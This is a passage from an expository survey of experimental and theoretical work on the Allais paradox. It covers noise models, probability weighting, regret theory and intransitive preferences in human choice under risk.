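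Many of the papers behind the common ratio data studied other subjects, such as politicians' decisions or the preferences of drug addicts, so the researchers had little reason to suppress a null result. But experimenters may still have copied ratios and prizes that were known to produce the effect, and the count would have been different if the literature had favoured others. For this reason Blavatskyy and colleagues reserve judgement on whether the 59 per cent is strong evidence against expected utility.

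### The noise objection

People often answer the same question differently when asked it again. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students in Zurich make each choice between lotteries eleven times. In the choices that tested Allais's effects, students picked the same option all eleven times in only 42 per cent of cases, and every student was inconsistent at least once. Economists describe such behaviour with random utility models, in which part of an agent's utility varies randomly from one occasion to the next.

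The economist Graham Loomes warned in 2005 that randomness of this kind can produce a common ratio effect in someone who otherwise maximises expected utility. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues used this point to challenge the whole experimental literature in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024).

Suppose a man slightly prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The advantage of the certain sum, in expected utility, is:

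*d = u($3,000) − 0.8u($4,000)*

When the experimenter divides the probabilities by four, the advantage of the safer option also shrinks to a quarter:

*0.25u($3,000) − 0.2u($4,000) = d/4*

Each time he compares two options, a random error pushes his judgement one way or the other. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to d. In the first choice, the safe option's advantage is one standard deviation, so he picks it 84 per cent of the time. In the second, the safer option's advantage is a quarter of a standard deviation, so he picks it only 60 per cent of the time. His preferences satisfy independence throughout, but random errors outweigh the smaller advantage more often.

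If his errors in the two choices are independent, he will switch from safe to risky 34 per cent of the time (0.84 × 0.40) and from risky to safe about 10 per cent of the time (0.16 × 0.60). An experimenter who compared the two kinds of switch among a hundred people like him would report a common ratio effect.

Noise alone can't push this man's share of safe choices below 50 per cent, since he still prefers the safer option. Among Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, the share fell from 80 per cent to 35. But the share in a group of people with different preferences can fall below 50 per cent even if every member is a noisy expected utility maximiser. In an appendix to the same paper, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) give an example in which two-thirds of people prefer the safe option in both choices and one-third prefer the risky one. The first group never errs when the safe option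 is certain but picks at random when the probabilities are small, while the second group never errs in either choice. The proportion choosing the safe option then falls from two-thirds to one-third.

The appendix also gives the largest possible fall. If each group can be noisier in either choice, a share that starts at 80 per cent can fall to 30, so Kahneman and Tversky's result is possible without any violation of independence. If both groups must be noisier in the scaled-down choice, as the argument about shrinking advantages implies, the share can fall only to 40 per cent, and their result is slightly below that.

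The argument about shrinking advantages does not apply to the common consequence effect. In the 100-ticket problem, the safe option's advantage is 0.11u(1m) − 0.10u(5m) − 0.01u(0) in both choices, so noise of a constant size would not change the proportion of people choosing it. Noise could produce the effect only if it differed between the two choices, perhaps because a certain million is easier to evaluate than a gamble.

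Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, question the noise model. The model adds a separate error to each lottery as a whole, so a person's ranking of lotteries on any given occasion almost certainly violates independence. They ask why such a person should be the benchmark for expected utility maximisation. In one of their examples, the person never chooses a sure $10 over a 90 per cent chance of $30, but chooses the $10 option 21 per cent of the time when both probabilities are divided by four.

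They prefer a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which a person's utility for money fluctuates. She might value $3,000 a little more today than yesterday, but each day she ranks all lotteries by their expected utility. Dividing the probabilities by four then shrinks the noise and the safe option's advantage by the same factor, so someone who picks the safe option 84 per cent of the time will still do so. Under this model, any real difference between the shares choosing the safe option before and after the division refutes expected utility.

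Which model fits people better is an empirical question, and inelegance alone is no reason to dismiss the first. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite many experiments in which people make more mistakes when two options are closer in value, as the man does when the probabilities shrink. A test that works under either kind of noise would avoid the problem.

### Asking for a valuation instead of a choice

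McGranaghan and colleagues tried to find such a test by asking people to name a sum of money. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, they would ask what certain sum would be exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and then what prize, at a 25 per cent chance, would be exactly as good as a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. An expected utility maximiser gives the same answer to both questions, because the second only divides the probabilities by four. Someone who answers $2,800 and then $3,200 has a genuine common ratio preference. She would take a certain $3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but would turn down a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 for a 20 per cent chance of $4,000.

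Noise will make the two answers differ on any one occasion, but if it raises answers as often as it lowers them, neither should be systematically higher. McGranaghan and colleagues ran the test online with 900 people and found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference, although individuals varied widely. They then gave the same people ordinary pairs of choices and showed that noise could produce a common ratio effect even in those whose valuations showed no such preference.

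The result depends on how noise affects valuations. Comparing average answers can mislead if people are risk averse and the noise affects their utilities. The 2022 appendix shows that, under the standard noise model, the bias is towards finding a common ratio preference, so it can't explain why the experiment found none. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid proved that, with other patterns of noise, any two positive averages are compatible with expected utility.

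The other method counts how often the second answer is higher than the first. It works if the errors in the two answers are jointly symmetric, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that correlated errors can produce any frequency. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also doubt the symmetry assumption. They measured how long their students took to make each choice, and the timing was incompatible with symmetric noise in 10.5 per cent of cases, and in 39 per cent in another data set.

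Valuations and choices also may not measure the same thing. People regularly put a higher price on one gamble but choose another, and Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) confirmed that this disparity is systematic. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, found that people responded differently to the common ratio problem depending on whether they chose between the options, priced them or rated how happy each would make them. A null result for valuations therefore doesn't prove that the effect in choices is noise.

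But choices are not necessarily the better guide. *Ranking versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* reports an experiment in which people ranked lotteries instead of choosing between two at a time. The results suggest that much of the common ratio effect may come from pairwise choice, though other violations of expected utility persisted in the rankings.

### Does the majority change sides?

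Echenique and Tserenjigmid return to choices but use a stricter test, counting a common ratio effect only if most choices favour the safe option in the first problem and the risky one in the second. The man in the noise example would be classed as an expected utility maximiser, since he chooses the safe option most of the time in both problems (84 and 60 per cent). Dividing his probabilities by four weakens his preference without changing its direction. They prove that the test gives the right answer under a wide range of noise models, including both of those above.

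Blavatskyy and colleagues collected 143 common ratio designs. The proportion choosing the safe option fell in 79 per cent of them. The majority switched from safe to risky in 41 per cent and from risky to safe in 7 per cent. About half of the apparent effects therefore remain under the stricter test of a majority switch, and most of those are in the direction Allais predicted. In the 2024 experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, the majority switched in each direction 10 per cent of the time.

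Part of the difference may come from the choice of prizes and probabilities. A majority can switch only if the two options are close enough in value, and earlier experimenters had picked their numbers accordingly. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated the choices of a person who follows prospect theory, a rival to expected utility that builds in the common ratio effect. They used every combination of whole-number prizes up to 10, with the probabilities and the ratio varying in steps of a tenth. The preference reversed in only 383 of the 3,645 cases (10.5 per cent), and in each of these the certain sum was within 20 per cent of the gamble's average payout. An experimenter who picks numbers more or less arbitrarily should therefore expect few reversals, even from people who violate independence.

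This explains why the effect was rare in the 2024 data, but not why the reverse effect was equally common. The simulated person never showed the reverse effect, because her preferences in the other 3,262 cases were consistent with expected utility.

Most of the 143 designs fall within the limits that McGranaghan and colleagues derived for a crowd of noisy expected utility maximisers, but those limits are so wide that an experiment could hardly ever refute the theory. In a second simulation, Echenique and Tserenjigmid generated 10,000 experiments on people who follow prospect theory. Only 3 fell outside the limits on the side of the common ratio effect, while the majority test correctly rejected expected utility in 9,727.

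The weakness of the majority test is that most experiments survey many different people. In the example where the proportion choosing the safe option falls from two-thirds to one-third, the majority choice changes even though no individual's underlying preference has changed. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that a population's choices are informative only to the extent that its members share some preferences. We can't tell from the 143 designs whether they do. Even where the original experimenters had repeated a task, Blavatskyy and colleagues kept only the first round, to exclude the effects of learning.

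### Testing one person at a time

The Zurich experiment avoids this difficulty because each student faced every choice eleven times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also used the students' response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. For each choice, they counted how many times a student had picked each option within one second, two seconds and so on. If one option was never behind and was ahead at some point, they concluded that the student preferred it. They had proved earlier that, in a very broad family of models, any model that fits such data must give that option the higher utility, whatever the shape of the noise.

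This method identified a preference in 89 per cent of cases. In one of the three common ratio problems, students chose between 16 Swiss francs for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 21, and then between a 25 per cent chance of 16 and a 20 per cent chance of 21. Across the three problems, 9 to 14 per cent of students preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, and 52 to 65 per cent preferred it when the probabilities were smaller. These figures already allow for noise, and the students knew that one of their choices would determine their pay.

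The common consequence effect was weaker. In two of the three problems, the proportion who preferred the riskier option rose from about 35 per cent to just over 50 per cent when the certain prize was no longer available. In the other problem, about a third preferred the riskier option in both choices.

Using a different method, Loomes and Pogrebna (2014) had similarly found in *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice* that adding random noise to a theory that includes the independence axiom could not explain most individuals' departures from the axiom. The Zurich data make it hard to argue that the common ratio effect is only noise, but they come from 115 students and a few problems that resemble the classic ones.

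### Beyond the classic numbers

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report a much broader test in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*. They recruited 2,102 people online and tested 20 combinations of the gamble's winning probability and the common ratio. Each combination links three choices. In one example, the first choice is between $27 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of $35. The second is between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of $27 and a 9 per cent chance of $35. The third is between a 10 per cent chance of $27 and a 9 per cent chance of $35.

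Comparing the first choice with the third tests for the common ratio effect, and comparing the second with the third tests for the common consequence effect. Comparing the first with the second tests another implication of independence, that a mixture can't be better than both of its parts. The gamble in the second choice mixes the two options in the first, with a 90 per cent weight on the certain $27, so anyone who prefers $27 to the first gamble should also prefer it to the second.

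The researchers again relied mainly on valuations, but this time they found a common ratio preference, which grew stronger as the ratio fell and disappeared at the two largest ratios. The common consequence effect was small and in Allais's direction when the gamble had a high chance of winning, but it reversed, often strongly, when that chance was lower. This fits the earlier finding that an equal split between the top prize and nothing tends to reverse the effect. Many people also liked mixtures, turning down the whole gamble but accepting a small share of it. Ordinary choices by the same participants showed the same average patterns.

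The most common combination, which made up only 15 per cent of observations, was a common ratio preference, a reversed common consequence preference and a liking for mixtures. It breaks independence in three ways, and none of the leading rival theories predicts it. The researchers estimate that about half of the variation in valuations reflects real differences in preferences and the rest is noise.

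McGranaghan and colleagues now agree with their critics that the common ratio effect reflects a real preference near the classic numbers. They still disagree about how much of the older evidence it explains and whether majorities or valuations measure it better. Experiments that record one answer per person can't resolve this, because people with stable but different preferences can produce the same totals as people who violate the axiom. Researchers would need to repeat the Zurich procedure across the range of probabilities in the 2026 study, which found that the direction of the common consequence effect depends on the numbers chosen.

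## Are the violations preferences or mistakes?

When Leonard Savage first saw Allais's problem, he violated his own theory by taking the certain prize in the first choice and the riskier gamble in the second. Then he laid the prizes out by ticket number and saw that only eleven of the 100 tickets mattered to either decision. On those eleven he preferred the certain prize, so he changed his second choice to match. He wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

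Allais did not think the choices in his paradox were mistakes, and he believed someone could study Savage's table and sensibly keep both choices. Mongin (2017) argues that Allais meant the paradox as an argument about how a rational person chooses, and that economists only came to treat it as an experimental refutation around the late 1970s.

The Zurich experiment can't settle this disagreement. Repeating a choice eleven times filters out random errors, but a student who uses the same mistaken shortcut every time will look just like one with a stable preference.

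### Weighting probabilities by rank

If the reversals are preferences, some formula other than expected utility should describe them. Most of the candidates replace probabilities with decision weights. A weighting function w typically raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, while leaving 0 and 1 alone. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, use this example, with numbers that George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated in 1996:

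*w(p) = p^0.74 / [p^0.74 + (1 − p)^0.74]^(1/0.74)*

A 10 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.159 and a 20 per cent chance a weight of 0.251. If people weighted each outcome separately, a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $100 and another 10 per cent chance of $99 would get a combined weight of 0.317. They would then prefer it to a 20 per cent chance of $100, which is plainly better.

The economist John Quiggin avoided this problem in 1982 with rank-dependent utility. List the outcomes from the best, x₁, to the worst, xₙ. The value of the lottery is then:

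*π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ), where πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)*

The weight on an outcome is w applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus w applied to the probability of doing strictly better. In the example, $100 gets 0.159 and $99 gets only the remaining 0.092, so the agent prefers the 20 per cent chance of $100. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If w is nonlinear, the agent can still rank every lottery consistently, but she violates independence. Some philosophers defend this kind of weighting as rational.

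Tversky and Kahneman adopted the idea in 1992 for cumulative prospect theory, the revised version of their 1979 theory. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now:

*V = Σπᵢ⁺v(xᵢ) over the gains + Σπⱼ⁻v(xⱼ) over the losses*

The weights for gains follow the rank-dependent formula. The weights for losses are calculated from the worst loss upwards, possibly with a different weighting function. The value function v is steeper for losses than for gains, so people are loss averse, and most would refuse an even chance of winning or losing $100. When no outcome is a loss, the theory is the same as rank-dependent utility.

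Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem involves only gains. With Chambers and Echenique's weighting function and a utility of x^0.54 for x dollars, the four options have these values:

| Option | Weight on the prize | Utility of the prize | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 1 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.700 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.291 | 75.4 | 22.0 |
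| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.251 | 88.1 | 22.1 |

This person takes the certain $3,000 and then the 20 per cent chance of $4,000, as the majority did. She chooses the $4,000 only if its weight is more than 0.856 times the weight on the $3,000, because 0.856 is the utility of $3,000 divided by the utility of $4,000. The ratio of the weights is 0.700 in the first choice, where the probabilities are 80 and 100 per cent, and 0.863 in the second, where they are 20 and 25 per cent. For an expected utility maximiser, it would be 0.8 in both.

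The second choice is close to a tie. Chambers and Echenique point out that raising the 25 per cent chance to 27 per cent gives the safer option a value of 23.1, which is enough to make it the preferred option again. If we allow the mixing probability in the independence axiom to be off by 0.02, these choices no longer violate the axiom.

They also prove a general result about people who almost satisfy the axioms. Suppose we value each lottery by its matching ticket, as in the proof of the theorem, and the ticket for a mixture is always within ε of the average of the tickets for its parts. Then some expected utility function stays within (n − 1)ε of the person's own valuation of any lottery with n outcomes. But 0.02 is enough to repair only this one problem. For lotteries with a single prize, the weighting function differs from the true probability by up to 0.1. Expected utility may be a useful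 approximation for such a person, but a small departure from it can still be a genuine preference.

### Contests between the theories

Prospect theory fits the choices people make in Allais's problems because Kahneman and Tversky designed it to. A fairer test is whether it and its rivals can describe people's choices across many other gambles.

In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994), John Hey and Chris Orme had 80 people choose between 100 pairs of gambles on two occasions. They fitted expected utility and several rival theories to each person's choices, allowing for random error. For about two-fifths of the participants, no rival fit significantly better than expected utility. Hey and Orme concluded that "EU plus noise" was a reasonable approximation of people's choices and that economists should study the noise before inventing more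 theories.

In the same year, David Harless and Colin Camerer pooled 23 data sets in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*. A theory that permits more patterns of choice will fit more data, so they weighed each theory's fit against the number of patterns it permitted. Expected utility did well when both gambles in a pair had the same possible outcomes, and badly when one had a possible outcome that the other lacked. Allais's first choice is of the second kind, because only the alternative to the certain million carries a chance of winning nothing.

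One theory of choice may not fit everyone. In *Risk and Rationality* (2010), Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper sorted people into types by how they valued gambles in two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one. In all three, roughly 80 per cent weighted probabilities as prospect theory describes, while the other 20 per cent came close to maximising the average payout. Almost everyone could be clearly assigned to one type or the other.

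These studies all assume particular formulas. Aluma Dembo, Shachar Kariv, Matthew Polisson and John Quah avoided this in *Ever Since Allais* (2021). They had people divide a budget between assets that paid out in different circumstances, at prices that changed from round to round, and then tested the axioms directly with methods like Afriat's theorem. Most people violated independence, but these violations were small compared with how far their choices were from fitting any consistent ranking that always favoured more money over less. Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory both require such a ranking, so for these people, either theory would explain only the smaller part of their departure from expected utility.

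For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices on roughly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to find the best utility and probability weighting functions instead of picking the functions in advance. Allowing probability weighting improved the predictions, and letting the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows, improved them further.

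Many people depart systematically from expected utility. Probability weighting describes part of the pattern but does not explain why it occurs. Someone may give a 90 per cent chance too little weight because she values certainty, or because she guesses what the chance is worth instead of working it out.

### The same pattern without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate preferences from mistakes by removing the risk. He described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, the participant received the contents of one randomly chosen box. In the "mirror" version, she received the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50. A cautious person can reasonably value the lottery at less than $22.50, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake that costs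 money.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by choosing between each set of boxes and a rising series of sure sums. They showed the usual pattern with the lotteries, overvaluing small chances of a gain, undervaluing large ones, and doing the reverse with losses. The pattern was 97 per cent as strong with the mirrors. Loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong, even though the mirrors used to measure it could not produce a loss unless people chose badly. People who misvalued mirrors more also tended to show a stronger pattern with lotteries (a correlation of 0.62), and only 14 per cent showed it with lotteries alone.

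Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a response to complexity. People use a shortcut to avoid the effort of combining many amounts into one value. Making the arithmetic easier had little effect, which suggests that the arithmetic itself was not the obstacle. When university students played for five times the stakes, the pattern in lotteries weakened. It weakened more in mirrors, where it was 82 per cent as strong as in lotteries.

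Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue in a comment on the paper that the experiment confused participants. Three-quarters of them got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median valuation of a mirror was correct, while the median valuation of a lottery still followed prospect theory. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of participants gave valuations such as a higher price for a 10 per cent chance of $25 than for a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

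Confusion can produce the valuations that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a row of the price list at random will, on average, land near the middle, at around $12, which far overvalues a 10 per cent chance of $25 and far undervalues a 90 per cent chance. If the same people are careless in both tasks, their errors with lotteries and mirrors will also be correlated.

In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea objects to the switch from means to medians. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of every mirror differed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries remained strongly correlated. About three-quarters of all deviations ran in the predicted direction. He also says he designed the questions to teach people the rules, and that error rates fell sharply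 as people worked through the questions.

The reply shows that some people who understood the rules still misvalued mirrors. It doesn't rule out carelessness, because careless answers would push the mean the same way. The typical person in this group priced the mirrors correctly but not the lotteries, which is hard to explain unless risk itself matters to her. Experiments that replace the price list with simple choices might help, but their results so far conflict. Ferdinand Vieider found that people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries, while George Wu found large differences.

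Oprea did not test Allais's problems, but his results bear on them through the weighting function. The curve that produces the common ratio reversal in the table above also appears in his mirrors, where there are no probabilities to weight. If people would correct the valuations behind that curve in a mirror, they might want to correct them in a lottery too.

### Who changes their mind?

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students Allais's problem, showed them written arguments for and against the independence axiom, and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom did so again. For decades, many economists took this as evidence that the violations were real preferences rather than mistakes.

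Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reopened the question by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow. They showed 110 participants, mostly students, a set of axioms as diagrams with coloured circles in place of lotteries. Participants could either have a choice made according to a rule or choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. To detect people who would agree to anything, the set also included the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of independence, someone who prefers A to B must pick the mixture containing B.

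Eighty-three per cent of the participants selected independence, and 14 per cent selected its opposite. But when they chose between lotteries, three-quarters of those who had selected independence broke it at least once. The researchers then showed them the rule beside the choices that broke it, and let them change the choices, drop the rule or leave things as they were. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person changed their choices to follow the rule. They later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, focusing on independence and its opposite.

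| Response to a conflict | Independence, laboratory | Opposite, laboratory | Independence, online | Opposite, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the conflict | 47% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 34% | 24% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 16% | 28% | 24% | 22% |
| Changed something else | 3% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Number of conflicts | 96 | 29 | 471 | 216 |

In the laboratory, across all six axioms, people changed their choices in 47 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13 per cent. Independence did worse than average, but students who resolved a conflict still changed their choices to fit it about twice as often as they dropped it. The online results are more troubling for Savage, because people there were as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite rule as to fit independence, even though the opposite rule makes no sense. Some people who revised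 their choices to fit independence may therefore have been following whatever rule was on the screen.

The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, in which the obvious answers are wrong. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the axiom (36 per cent against 17). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27 per cent against 30). The more reflective group sided with the axiom less often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if violations were simply lapses that clear thinking corrects.

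People who leave a conflict in place aren't clearly defending Allais either, since many may just be tired. In the laboratory, people left conflicts in place at 31 per cent of their first opportunities to revise and 40 per cent of their last. That difference could be chance, but in a version where they had to pay $1 to reject a rule, and so faced more conflicts, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that all such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching", which makes it hard to tell persuasion from insight.

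About a third of violations of independence disappear when people see that their choices conflict with the axiom, so Savage's change of mind was common but not typical. We can't tell from the experiments how many of the other violations persist because people are convinced their choices are right.

### Adding regret to the outcome

Someone who stands by both of her choices in Allais's problem might explain that winning nothing is worse when she could have had a million for certain. If she gambles in the first choice and loses, she has given up a certain million. In the second, she would probably have won nothing anyway. The usual analysis treats winning nothing as the same outcome in both cases.

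Suppose an agent treats getting nothing after passing up a sure million as a different outcome from ordinarily getting nothing. She gives the first a utility of −1, the second 0, 1 million a utility of 1, and 5 million 1.15. In Allais's first choice, the gamble is worth 0.10 × 1.15 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.995, so she takes the certain million, which is worth 1. In the second, she takes the 10 per cent chance of 5 million, worth 0.115, over the 11 per cent chance of 1 million, worth 0.11. She therefore makes both of Allais's choices while maximising expected utility.

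Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, turn this idea into a general theory. They define an outcome as everything relevant to the decision: which option the person chose, what it gave her, and what each rejected option would have given her. They show that an agent who maximises the expected value of a utility function over these fuller outcomes satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. To fit the common ratio reversal, they use a formula for regret that David Bell proposed in 1982. If someone receives y and the other option would have paid z, her utility is:

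*y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z))*

The last part is positive when she did better than the alternative and negative when she did worse, and it grows faster on the negative side. Koch and colleagues report that a λ of 0.003 or more produces both majority choices when the two gambles have separate draws. Regret could therefore explain the choices, but it would have to be extreme. At a λ of 0.003, missing out on $4,000 feels as bad as losing more than $160,000.

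Milder regret can have the same effect. Suppose that missing out on $1,000, $3,000 or $4,000 is as bad for a person as losing $100, $1,500 or $2,000 respectively, and that she otherwise cares only about the average payout. The certain $3,000 is worth $2,920 to her, because the other gamble would have paid $1,000 more 80 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth $2,900, so she takes the certain $3,000. In the second choice, the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth $500 and the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 is worth $445, so she switches to the gamble with the larger prize.

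Regret depends on what the rejected option would have paid, so this explanation can be tested by using the same ticket to determine what both options pay. In the 100-ticket version of Allais's problem, someone who gambles and draws ticket 100 learns that the other option would have paid her a million. This is true in both choices, so her regret is the same each time, and the reversal should disappear if regret causes it.

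The evidence partly fits this explanation. In *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, Weber (2007) found that the Allais effect vanished when the display split the outcomes into separate parts, and Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues found fewer violations when they presented the options in a table. But these displays also make it easier to notice that the shared prizes cancel out, and noticing this led Savage to correct himself. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to link the draws without making the cancellation easier to see.

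Without such restrictions on how regret works, the theory becomes very hard to refute. The common ratio problem has three amounts of money, so ordinary expected utility has three utilities. Two of them only fix the scale, which leaves one free number, and two choices are enough to contradict the theory. If each outcome also includes what the other option would have paid, there are nine combinations and seven free numbers, and the same two choices no longer contradict the theory.

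The axioms also cover some comparisons involving options that no real agent could carry out. Koch and colleagues ask the agent to rank policies that only an oracle could follow, such as giving a drug to exactly those patients who would live with it and die without it. They use these rankings to determine the utility function, but accept that real policies cannot depend on such knowledge.

A further difficulty outside the laboratory is that a doctor sees what happened to a patient under one treatment but never what would have happened under the other. She can estimate the survival rate for each treatment, but not how often a patient would survive under one and die under the other. Koch and Imai showed in 2025 that expected utility can be calculated from the separate rates only if the utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each treatment's result. Bell's formula is not such a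 sum, so the expected utility it gives cannot be calculated from those rates alone.

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raise a different objection with a game of Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. Suppose an agent gives full credit for surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed her, but only half credit for the reverse. If the two guns' results are independent, she chooses the first gun, although it is more likely to kill her. Koch and colleagues answer that the same utilities could make sense for a judge deciding whether to impose bail, who thinks causing a crime by detaining someone is worse than failing to prevent one. In that case, satisfying the axioms doesn't show that a choice is sensible, which depends on whether the regret or blame deserves that much weight.

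The analyst also has to use the fuller outcomes at every step. Koch and colleagues show that if the analyst goes back to describing options only by the money they pay, and compares them two at a time, a person who feels regret may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

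## Are people's preferences transitive and complete?

Regret can make a person's choices cyclic, and so can the more ordinary habit of ignoring small differences. An employer might care most about intelligence but distrust gaps of three points or less on an IQ test. When two candidates' scores are that close, he hires the more experienced one, and otherwise he hires the one with the higher score. If three candidates apply, each scoring two points higher than the one before but with somewhat less experience, he prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. But the third scores four points higher than the first, so he prefers the third to the first.

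### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles like the employer's in the laboratory, using five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the bigger difference between a and e and choose the better chance. Anyone who makes both kinds of choice violates transitivity.

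Tversky did not expect everyone to behave this way, so he first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates. Eight of them chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and the better chance of winning when choosing between a and e. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose from each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering their answers. He counted a student as preferring whichever gamble in a pair they picked more than half the time.

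By this measure, six of the eight had cyclic preferences, all in the direction Tversky had predicted. One student chose a over b in 75 per cent of trials, b over c in 85, c over d in 80 and d over e in 85, which suggests a ranking from a down to e. But when offered a and e, the student chose e 85 per cent of the time. Interviewed afterwards, one participant exactly described the rule of choosing by the prize when the gambles are close and by the chance of winning when they are far apart. Asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

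Since Tversky had picked the eight for their tendency to cycle, the result is weak evidence of how common cycles are. He acknowledged this, and wanted to know only whether anyone could produce them reliably. The spacing of the gambles also affected the results. Of 36 other students who took the screening test, 13 met the criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he widened the gaps in probability, and eight when he narrowed the gaps between prizes.

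### Cycles from regret

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, predicts cycles for a different reason. It compares two options in each state of the world, such as each ticket in a draw. Let Ψ(x, y) be the advantage of receiving x when the other option would have paid y, with Ψ(y, x) = −Ψ(x, y). If A pays a₁ to aₙ in the n possible states and B pays b₁ to bₙ, then A is preferred when:

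*p₁Ψ(a₁, b₁) + p₂Ψ(a₂, b₂) + … + pₙΨ(aₙ, bₙ) > 0*

The theory adds that people are averse to regret, in the sense that one large gap counts for more than two smaller gaps that add up to it:

*Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z) whenever x > y > z*

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, tested this prediction with sets of three options. In one of them, a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decided the payout:

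| Option | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | 0 | 0 |
| B | £8 | £8 | 0 |
| C | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Suppose a woman is choosing between gambles on a draw from 100 tickets. A pays £18 on tickets 1–30, B pays £8 on tickets 1–60, and C pays £4 on every ticket. She gets 5 units of satisfaction from £4, 8 from £8, 15 from £18 and none from winning nothing. She compares two gambles by squaring the difference in satisfaction on each ticket and adding up the squares in favour of each gamble. Between A and B, A is ahead by 7 units on 30 tickets and B by 8 units on another 30, so she prefers B. Between B and C, B is ahead by 3 units on 60 tickets (60 × 9 = 540) and C by 5 units on 40 (40 × 25 = 1,000), so she prefers C. Between C and A, C is ahead by 5 units on 70 tickets (70 × 25 = 1,750) and A by 10 units on 30 (30 × 100 = 3,000), so she prefers A, which makes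 her preferences intransitive.

A regret-averse person cannot have the opposite cycle, in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. All three totals would have to be positive, and so would their sum. But tickets 1 to 30 each contribute 49 + 9 − 100 = −42 to that sum, and every other ticket contributes a negative amount or zero. If she did not square the differences, each ticket's contribution would be zero. She would then be an ordinary expected utility maximiser and could not cycle in either direction.

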